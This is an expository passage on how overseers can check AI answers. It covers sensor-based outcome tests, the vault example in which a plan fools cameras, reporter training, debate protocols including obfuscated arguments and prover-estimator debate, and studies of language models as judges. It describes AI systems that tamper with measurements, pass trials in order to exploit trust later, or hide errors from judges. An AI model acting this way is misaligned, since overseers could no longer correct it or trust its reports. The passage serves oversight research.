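Waiting also assumes that the overseer can respond to a bad outcome. If a model wrongly forecasts a dry day, people get wet and the overseer trusts the model less. If it wrongly predicts that an engineered microbe will die out in the wild, the overseer discovers the error by releasing the microbe and may have no way to remove it.

This makes pL large in the formula for c. A 1 percent chance of a billion dollars in permanent damage means an expected damage of 10 million dollars, even if the release itself costs almost nothing. No payment could reverse some losses, such as the extinction of a species.

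An overseer can often begin with a reversible test. For example, a laboratory can grow the microbe in a sealed greenhouse and see whether it survives. This lowers the risk, but it doesn't test how the microbe would fare in the wild, where temperatures, species and soils are different. The greenhouse test can't show whether those differences could change the result, so someone still has to judge that.

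Refusing to act may not be safe either. If a disease is spreading quickly, a health agency that waits for certainty about a vaccine may allow people to die in the meantime. The overseer then has to compare two risks of irreversible harm before seeing the outcome of either choice.

Small trials are even weaker evidence if the model can recognise them, because a model that is building trust to exploit later will pass them all.

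### When the measurements themselves can be wrong

The main objection to outcome tests is that they cover only what the overseer measures. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with their vault example, in which the AI system carries out a sequence of actions whose predicted camera picture looks good to people. The picture can look good because the plan protects the diamond, but also because the plan lets a thief take it and leaves a fake, or feeds the camera a false image. People cannot follow the more complicated plans, so they may not know which kind they have approved. This can happen even if the system has no intent to deceive, because it searches for plans that produce good pictures, and both kinds do.

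The danger depends on which kind of plan is easier to find. Suppose one plan in ten million protects the diamond, and one in 100,000 loses it but looks good on camera. Then about 99 percent of the plans that pass the test will lose the diamond.

The overseer could add independent measurements, such as weighing the diamond, testing its hardness or pointing several cameras at each other. If a second sensor catches 999 of every 1,000 bad plans, only one plan in 100 million will fool both sensors, and about 91 percent of the plans that pass will be good. But if both sensors send their readings through the same computer, and a tenth of the bad plans that fool the first sensor do so by altering that computer, the second sensor won't catch those. About 91 percent of the passing plans will then still be bad, and adding more sensors on the same computer would barely help.

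Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to use many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and people would find out only by experience whether it can. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

The overseer can make tampering harder by choosing some measurements after the model has acted. Freivalds' check similarly picks its random column after the answer is given, and it has at least an even chance of catching any error. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a vault. A surprise inspection will catch a plan that altered only the known cameras, but a good enough fake may pass every inspection the overseer can think of. Choosing measurements afterward works best when the overseer understands how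 they could fail, and a model that understands the sensors better may know of failures the overseer has missed.

Christiano and colleagues would rather have the model report its own information about the diamond. They consider training a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Training could produce a reporter that translates the model's information into human terms, or one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training cases can't distinguish them. If the system replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the first reporter will reveal the swap, but the second will say the diamond is safe.

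## Judging an answer through argument between models

An overseer can have a second model look for faults in the first one's answer, instead of trusting one model to report what it knows. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to do this through a game. Two models see the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

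In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute is now about how long it takes to get a passport, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches, weather or other destinations.

### One path through the argument

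The full case for an answer includes every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. If each statement had three possible replies, ten rounds of replies would produce 59,049 lines of argument. A debate follows only one of them, with each debater choosing the reply that seems strongest. The result is evidence about the other lines only if both debaters argue well. Alice can win with a bad answer if Bob misses the best objection to it.

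Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow a large claim to a small one. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one model, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many are below 500,000, and subtracting that from her total gives her count for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and a second model, Bob, picks a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

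To state the general result, let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. Alice can win against perfect play exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The formula means that Alice has an opening statement that leaves her with an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, the formula describes NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, it describes PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, which interactive proofs can also check.

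Interactive proofs need only one supplier, but they also need a mathematically precise definition of a right answer. Many questions depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the theorem about interactive proofs fails in general when a computation has to consult a black box such as human judgement, and they get around this by having two models compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for such computations that use only one model.

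Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They regard this as an empirical question and tested it only in a very simple setting. Their judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them. A debate about the real world also needs some evidence that neither side can fake.

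### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A debate over how many primes there are of up to 1,000 binary digits needs only about 1,000 rounds. But Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to remove this assumption. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem requires, and can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

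Suppose a computation takes T steps, and some of them require human judgement. Alice writes out every step, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge checks that step, using only the earlier entries it depends on. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation. If all her steps are right, any step Bob names will pass the check.

For a computation of T steps, each honest debater does T log T operations, ignoring constant factors, or about 20 million when T is a million. The judge's time grows as l log T, where l is the length of one question to a human, and the number of such questions doesn't grow with T. The judge can also question copies of the debaters that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep up a lie.

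People don't always agree, so another version has Alice predict how likely a person is to say yes. In one example, she reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and gives a 75 percent probability that a human rater will find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

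Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a number K that limits their effect. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows as K², regardless of the computation's length.

Even when K is 1, settling one objection still takes about 20 million judgements with the constants in the published protocol. This figure does not estimate how many a practical debate would need, and a version the researchers verified in Lean uses different constants. The theorem also guarantees the right verdict only three times in five. To reduce the error to 1 percent, an overseer would need to take a majority vote over about 130 independent debates.

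Most of this human effort would go into training the debaters. When someone later uses the model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without human judges, and accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. The overseer doesn't need the models' skill, but has to run both of them, and Bob has to be good enough to find Alice's mistakes.

The method also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and debaters that predict human judgements very accurately. The researchers leave open what happens if people consistently misjudge some of the questions. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. The debaters then have to break it down and examine only part of it, so Bob again needs to know which part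 is wrong.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it.

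They also give a method that works for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is wrong. If A is true, the implication is false. If A is false, the implication holds, but the claim that A is true is false.

The debater can split each step again. To defend A, they pick another uncertain statement B and argue both that B implies A and that A follows from this implication. If A is true, both new steps are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Each round doubles the number of steps but leaves only one false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 steps with one error.

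In an argument with n steps and one unknown error, a random check finds the error with probability 1/n. With 1,024 steps, the judge would need 512 different checks for an even chance of finding it. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden error. If one random check finds nothing, the probability that the argument is sound rises to

1/(2 − 1/n),

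which is only 50.02 percent.

An honest debater who can't find the error in a long argument can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees one debater trust the argument and the other doubt it, and almost every step anyone checks turns out to be right.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. They chose judges who could reason well but didn't know much physics. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

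Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. In one, the debaters had written about 30 claims and laid out less than half of the argument. Their largest disagreement about a final claim was over whether it was 96 percent or about 100 percent likely to be true. But if an argument depended on 30 claims, each with an independent 96 percent chance of being true, it would have only a 29 percent chance of being right.

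One reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. Someone replied under the post that experts may recognise a suspicious approach only because they have solved many similar problems, and may be unable to justify their suspicion to the judge. They added that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust a large argument only if random checks would find even one flaw, or if the argument would hold despite a few flaws.

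### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use this kind of robustness to design a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
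2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the original claim would follow. The prover gains points, on average, if the new probabilities imply a different value for the claim in the direction it predicted. It loses points if they differ in the other direction.
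5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, with more points at stake.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 30 percent. An honest prover challenges this as too low and offers two subclaims that are both true and both necessary. If the estimator gives each an independent probability of 90 percent, together they imply 81 percent for the original claim, and the prover gains from the inconsistency. To stay consistent, the estimator would have to give each subclaim about 55 percent. The prover can then challenge one of those estimates as too low. Eventually the estimator either contradicts itself or has its estimate checked against a human judgement.

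Now suppose a dishonest prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither model can find it. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which that estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten subclaims again, the next error is at most about 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

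A dishonest estimator can exploit the same rule by slightly doubting every step of a correct argument. The argument must be stable to prevent this. Suppose each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. About a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 8 percent. A proof with 30 necessary steps has a ρ of 30, so a 2 percent chance of error in each step could give the proof a 60 percent chance of failing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

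If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, it can lose even when it is right. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so the overseer may reject good answers but is still protected against bad ones. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

The estimator's computation may be a bigger obstacle. The bound in the theorem includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and this is about a billion for ten subclaims. The prover therefore has to split a claim into very few parts at a time. A group of studies may also give a less stable result than the whole collection.

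Also, the theorem shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs this estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because the procedure requires the true answers. An overseer would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

Even then, the guarantee applies on average over many questions. Under the theorem's conditions, training should produce a prover that answers most of them correctly, but one debate doesn't establish that its answer is right. Freivalds' check, by contrast, limits the probability of accepting any given wrong matrix product.

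### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report "some positive signs" from earlier experiments on standard datasets, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges. A small experiment, *Deception Chess*, used people instead. A weak player chose moves with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weak player to lose.

In the first game, the organiser estimated the player's strength at roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, the advisers' at 1,500 to 1,600 and the computer opponent's at 1,200 to 1,300. The player won after about two and a half hours, but was 70 percent confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

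Part of this success was luck. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake. A dishonest adviser thought the move was good and argued against it by inventing a worry that the queen would get trapped. An engine later showed the worry was correct. The dishonest adviser had also been giving mostly good advice to build trust, but the computer played so badly that its game was lost before he could exploit that trust.

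The player reported that judging suggested moves was much easier than thinking of good ones, which supports the idea that checking can take less skill than solving. But in the next game, a beginner with advisers rated about 1,900 on Chess.com lost. He was running out of time and captured a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, though the honest one called it a horrible blunder. He said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who suggested the capture was lying. He had also misread chess notation during the game. The organiser held only these two games, too few to tell us much about how often such advice succeeds.

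Richard Willis tried a related chess exercise in *AI debate*, writing the answers of two imaginary AI advisers himself. One reader, who estimated his rating at around 1,450 on Chess.com, questioned both and was 75 percent confident in the deceptive one. Its recommended move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. Even after seeing the engine's evaluation, the reader couldn't tell why the position six moves later was losing.

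Willis's advisers answered the reader's questions but didn't respond to each other, so the honest one couldn't point out the flaw unless the reader asked about it. In a real debate the honest adviser could raise it unprompted, but the reader would still have to understand the objection. Irving and colleagues describe an easier method for the board game Go. Two copies of a strong program play out the disputed position, and the judge only has to count the final score. Chess advisers could do the same. The result would be good evidence if they were equally strong, though the side with the better position could still lose through a later mistake.

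### Knowledge learned from many examples

Playing out a position works because the rules settle the result, but many expert judgements have no such rules. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate focuses on, from knowledge that comes from learning and generalising from data. They think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many more answers than those experts could support with an explicit argument that a layperson could check at every step.

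Suppose a radiologist who has seen thousands of scans thinks a shadow is 80 percent likely to be a tumour. She can show a judge that its edge is irregular, but she learned how much weight to give that edge from the earlier scans. An opponent could agree about the edge but put the probability at 40 percent, and the judge couldn't determine from this scan alone which number is right.

If the radiologist has records, the debaters can argue about those instead. She might claim that 400 of 500 shadows with similar edges were tumours, and the opponent could challenge the count or the choice of cases. The judge can check both, but only because the radiologist can name the feature she relied on. If her impression depends on hundreds of slight differences that she can't describe, the judge doesn't know which earlier cases to compare.

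Prover-estimator debate has the same difficulty. A judgement based on many weak signals may well be stable, since a few wrong signals needn't change it. But an honest prover must also be able to break its answer into smaller and smaller subclaims until people can judge them, and get every subclaim right. Training a model to predict well doesn't ensure that it can do this.

Probabilities also make it harder to decide who won, because an exaggerated probability often looks more accurate than an honest one, as in forecasting. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the debaters with a rule that, like the Brier score, favours the honest estimate on average. This helps when the judge can eventually find out what happened, but not when the only evidence for the meaning of a disputed Klingon word is one model's trained sense of how people use it.

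## When checking one answer takes the whole skill

If the only evidence about a Klingon word is what one model learned in training about how people use it, an overseer may have to learn Klingon to judge the model's answer. The effort of checking the answer, c, is then about as great as the effort of learning the whole skill. A short calculation shows when this must happen.

### Trying every candidate

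Suppose a question has k possible answers, only one of them right, and the overseer has a check that needs nothing but the answer itself. An overseer without a model could run the check on each candidate in turn until one passed. This would solve the case with at most k checks, so

s ≤ kc,

which means that c is at least s/k.

Testing a DES key takes about as little work as this limit allows, since a search without tables may have to test all 2⁵⁶ keys. When k is this large, c can be tiny compared with s. But a yes-or-no question has only two candidate answers, so checking a bare yes or no takes at least half as much work as answering the question.

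The factor of one half allows for a check that accepts right answers but may run forever on wrong ones. The overseer would run such a check on yes and no side by side and stop when one passed. If the check also rejects wrong answers in the same time, a single run is enough, because rejecting yes establishes no. Then c is at least s, and the overseer might as well work out the answer themselves.

The limit applies only to reliable checks. To find the right answer by trying all k candidates, the overseer needs an error rate well below 1/k, or wrong answers will pass too. Repeating a randomised check lowers its error rate quickly, so reaching that level multiplies the work by only about log k. Repetition doesn't help a person who makes the same mistake every time, so a rough human check may take much less work than s/k.

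The limit is stricter for a check that shows which part of an answer is wrong. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Suppose a translation has 20 words and each word has ten candidates. An overseer who could check each word separately could produce the translation with at most 200 checks instead of 10²⁰, so each check must take at least s/200.

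R enters the calculation only when someone must learn the domain before solving a case. Let D be the part of R that covers one domain, such as a language, and let a be the effort one case takes someone who already has the skill. If there is no other way to solve the case, s is D + a. Suppose learning Klingon takes 1,000 hours and working out a sentence then takes five minutes. Checking a bare yes-or-no answer about that sentence would take at least 500 hours, and probably the full 1,000. D can still be far below R, because a frontier model has also learned chemistry, law and the other subjects in its training data.

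### Ways around the limit

The calculation assumes that the overseer can run the check alone, which isn't true if the check needs a certificate. For example, if a supplier answers "Is 1591 prime?" with "No, it's 43 × 37", the factors are a certificate that makes the answer trivial to check. Without a supplier, the overseer would have to guess the certificate as well as the answer. A certificate of m bits multiplies the number of attempts by up to 2ᵐ, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits, so the limit no longer matters in practice.

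Interaction has a similar effect. The coin test for graphs depends on the supplier's replies, so an overseer working alone couldn't use it to test candidate answers. A debate also depends on the debaters' work, so it can fail when neither can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

An experiment can make s much smaller, but the limit still applies. An engineer who wants to know whether a steel bar will hold ten tonnes can hang ten tonnes from it. The same test would check somebody else's answer, so c and s are about the same. Both are far smaller than the effort of learning to predict the strength of steel from its composition.

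When a dispute has been narrowed to two options, c is close to the effort needed to settle the question that remains. In the debate about counting primes, that question is whether one small number is prime, which the judge can easily work out. Narrowing helps much less if answering the last question still requires knowledge of the whole domain.

### The meaning of "qapla"

Christiano described such a case in 2020. Suppose people have plenty of text in English and plenty in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. They train a language model on all of it, and it becomes fluent in both. The model seems to have what it needs to translate, although some Klingon words will have no English equivalent and it will often be unsure what others mean. Christiano wants it to do its best anyway. It might explain that a word refers to a small animal that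 most Klingon speakers know, perhaps something like a frog.

A common way to train a model to give better answers is to have people choose between pairs of them. But people who don't know Klingon can't tell which of two explanations of Klingon is better. Debate doesn't easily solve this. Suppose two models debate whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". They can't easily break the question down into simpler ones. They could cite phrases that contain the word, but each phrase is weak evidence, so they would have to average over many. They would also have to agree on what the rest of each phrase means, which may be no easier than agreeing on "qapla".

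The models may not even be able to produce the phrases. Christiano points out that someone who can translate between Spanish and English doesn't remember every document that taught them what a particular word means. The same may be true of a language model, whose only justification for a meaning is that a very complicated hypothesis about Klingon fits the data. Beliefs of this kind are also a large part of why epistemic dominance is so demanding in *Towards formalizing universality*.

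When two meanings are in dispute and there is no certificate, c is at least half the effort needed to settle the meaning from the text. Settling it may require learning much of the language. The overseer can't replace that learning with an experiment because there are no Klingon speakers to ask.

Hiring more knowledgeable people would help with some questions today, since most of what language models have learned came from people. Christiano expected this to change as models learn things that no person knows, for example by writing code and seeing what works. If such a model predicts from learned intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money, its users face the same choice as the people in his particle accelerator example, who had to either approve a design they couldn't understand or do without it.

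### What a random sample can settle

An overseer can sometimes check an answer even when the evidence for it is weak and spread over a huge amount of text. Suppose one of the two models estimates that 60 percent of Klingon battle reports contain the word "qapla" and the other estimates 40 percent. The overseer can draw reports at random and count how many contain the word.

Hoeffding's inequality tells the overseer how many to draw. If n items are independent random draws and each has a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the sample average misses the true average by ε or more is at most

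2e^(−2nε²).

For an error of 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, n is ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060. The formula doesn't include the total number of reports, so 1,060 are enough whether the library holds a thousand reports or a billion.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the overseer can draw items independently and score each one. The overseer can draw Klingon phrases at random but can't score them, because whether a phrase supports "great success" depends on the other words in it, which the overseer doesn't know either.

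For example, suppose a common Klingon word means either "feast" or "snack". If it means "feast", 80 percent of the phrases favour "great success", and if it means "snack", only 30 percent do. With a sample of 1,060 phrases, the overseer can estimate both percentages to within five points but can't tell which one applies. Scoring more phrases in the same way would only make both estimates more precise.

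The overseer could instead give every possible dictionary a score between 0 and 1 for how well it makes sense of Klingon text. If the language has 10,000 words with two possible meanings each, there are 2^10,000 possible dictionaries. The overseer needs only about 1.4 million phrases, which a large library would have, to be 99 percent confident that every estimated score is within 0.05 of the true one. But the overseer would then have to find the best dictionary, and no computer could try them all. The overseer could avoid trying them all by training, as a model does, but would then be learning Klingon.

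### Dictionaries, helpers and shuffled conversations

The models could do this search and give the overseer the result. One reader suggested to Christiano that each debater write a Klingon–English dictionary. The judge would pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helped more in understanding it. A dictionary would be a kind of certificate, because the judge would only have to compare the two dictionaries on a sample of passages.

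Christiano replied that making the debaters write full dictionaries over and over would probably take too much work. Most knowledge of a language doesn't fit in a dictionary either, and someone who relies on one to read Spanish is a mediocre translator. He preferred a model that could answer questions about meaning.

He proposed training this helper model alongside the language model. People would read Klingon phrases with the helper's explanations and predict the next word, and training would adjust the helper to improve their predictions. They would then use the same helper to judge translations, and those judgements would train the translator. This applies the idea behind imitative generalization, which is to find the picture of the world that leads people to the best forecasts.

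A helper can improve people's predictions without explaining anything correctly. Another reader gave the example of a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell people the word, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, people would predict the right word without learning what the text means.

Christiano had the same concern, since the helper could be just another copy of the Klingon model. To avoid this, training would have to favour helpers that really explain things, even before their predictions are tested. For translation, he thought a crude preference for explaining the meaning of terms might be enough. He had no credible way to do this for complicated programs in general, and he called the whole proposal a "vague hope".

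Next-word predictions may also be a slow way to settle small differences. Suppose people predict the next word correctly 41 percent of the time if they take "qapla" to mean "great success" and 40 percent of the time if they take it to mean "minor success". To tell these rates apart, the overseer would want to measure each to within half a percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 106,000 predictions for each meaning. At a minute per prediction, the comparison would take more than 3,500 hours, over three times as long as learning Klingon in the earlier example.

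In 2025, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai proposed a test for translators of animal communication that doesn't need a reference translation. The translator translates each turn of a conversation separately, and a judge compares the translated turns in their original order with a shuffled version. If the translator is making up fluent sentences unrelated to the source, the judge should prefer the original order only about half the time. In a sample of 1,060 conversations, a preference of 60 percent would be very unlikely to come from chance.

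Such a test could expose a translator that hadn't learned Klingon, but it probably couldn't show whether "qapla" means a minor success or a great one, because a story usually makes as much sense either way. A translator that swapped the winner and loser of every battle might also pass. Another of Christiano's readers suggested training a translator to write Klingon that a Klingon language model rates as probable. This has a similar weakness, because a sentence can be natural Klingon and still be the wrong translation.

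### Judges that can't answer the question

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether language models can judge answers that they couldn't have produced. They had models write 128 answers to each question, score their own answers and keep the best-scoring ones. If accuracy rises after this filtering, the model can recognise some right answers that it doesn't reliably produce.

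Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights correctly answered about 14, 29 and 41 percent of 3,610 factual questions, and filtering raised these figures by less than one percentage point. According to the researchers, a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so looking at a proposed answer adds little.

The researchers expected a larger effect on sudoku, since solving large sudokus is much harder than checking them. On 288 small puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-weight model's accuracy from about 9 to 26 percent. But it didn't improve the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy, which stayed at 2 percent. A short program can check these puzzles almost instantly, so c is tiny for an overseer who uses one. An overseer who asks a small language model instead may get no useful check.

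Later work has qualified the result on facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when the researchers supplied a score, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different wrong answers. Song and colleagues' models judged their own mistakes, and an error in what a model has learned is likely to make it both produce a wrong answer and accept it.

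GPT 5.4's judgements also show why the limit on c requires a reliable check. Suppose a game has 1,000 plausible scores and the model accepts 12 percent of the wrong ones. If it checked every score, it would accept about 120 wrong ones. The model can therefore be useful for judging a proposed score even if it can't find the right one by elimination.

Recognising a fact still takes some learning. Davidson and colleagues trained eight smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. In the tests on real-world data, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 could neither recognise nor state facts about events with too little coverage, such as old lottery draws. An overseer may therefore be able to check a factual answer with only part of D, but would still need some of it.

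Training on a corrected fact led the smaller models to state the new answer, but they also kept accepting the old one. An overseer who used such a model as a judge might approve outdated answers.

Judging gets harder when an answer requires both specialist knowledge and reasoning. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from language models to these questions and 40 others on maths and reasoning. The researchers compared the models' judgements with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

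Without a correct reference answer, the models agreed closely with the experts only on questions the models could answer themselves. When OpenAI's GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its agreement with the experts (kappa) on which of two responses was better fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Reference answers written by experts largely fixed this, and with them a model with 7 billion weights could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

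But an expert has to solve the case to write a reference answer. Each question and answer took the professionals about an hour to write and verify, so every question takes the overseer s, plus a little more for the comparison. The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had supplied for an older benchmark were wrong or had invalid reasoning. When they deliberately gave the judges wrong references, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference.

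An overseer may be able to give a judge the relevant knowledge instead of the answer. On 500 pairs of answers, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 64.5 percent for an unaided judge, 85.2 percent for one with the relevant knowledge and 91.9 percent for one with a reference answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent. In this test, most of what the judge lacked was information that fits on a page, unlike knowledge of how a whole language works.

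References are less useful when many answers are acceptable. In a test on 310 summaries, a judge given a reference summary tended to object to more correct sentences, though under one of the two scoring methods the increase could have been chance. Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

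### Stronger models and track records

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has special insight into its own answers that makes it the best judge of them. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which answers were right on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Qwen, which answered 83.5 percent of the questions correctly, was better at judging both models' answers, including Llama's own, than Llama, which answered 78.3 percent correctly.

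When the researchers hid the answers and asked only whether a model would get the question right, the two judges did about equally well. This suggests that Qwen's advantage came from knowing more of the right answers. Neither model predicted its own success better than the other model predicted it.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, with 8 billion weights, to predict whether an answer is right, using past answers from eight models labeled right or wrong. Its predictions on MMLU were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those based on Llama3-70B's confidence in its own answers. The small model's skill carried over well to other models' answers, but less well to other sets of questions. An overseer needs thousands of questions with known answers to train such a judge, and the Klingon case has none.

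Statistics can correct a weak judge only so far. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a model is right, and has a few expert labels and as many labels from a cheap judge as they like. They can use the cases with both kinds of label to measure the judge's bias, then subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this is close to the best the overseer can do without a biased estimate. The judge's labels improve precision by at most as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by

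1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'.

If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, the overseer needs at least 500 expert labels to match the precision of 1,000. The proof assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time and that judging is about as hard as answering. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

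### Small models and Olympiad proofs

Judging a proof can be much easier than writing one. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, had a balanced accuracy of 76.6 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 87.7 percent. This 11-point difference is surprisingly small, because frontier models are far better than small ones at solving such problems.

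The small models mostly went wrong by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In other cases it supplied an argument missing from the proof, then graded the proof as if the argument had been there. The researchers had an AI coding agent search for instructions that would prevent these mistakes. One such instruction tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed any repairs, so that filling a gap now counts as finding one.

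In nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of twelve such instructions led GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, to the actual error. But some of the stricter instructions also led it to reject up to 37 percent of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore used twelve runs with a different mix of instructions and accepted a proof only if at least eight runs approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, slightly above the frontier models. Three repeated judgements also agreed on 92 percent of proofs, up from 77 percent.

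These results don't conflict with the limit on c, because a proof contains the steps that lead to its conclusion, so the judge can follow them without having to find them. The judge also needs only the kind of mathematics that appears throughout a model's training data. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, the responses could contain reasoning too, but a judge that didn't know an accounting rule couldn't tell whether a response had applied it correctly.

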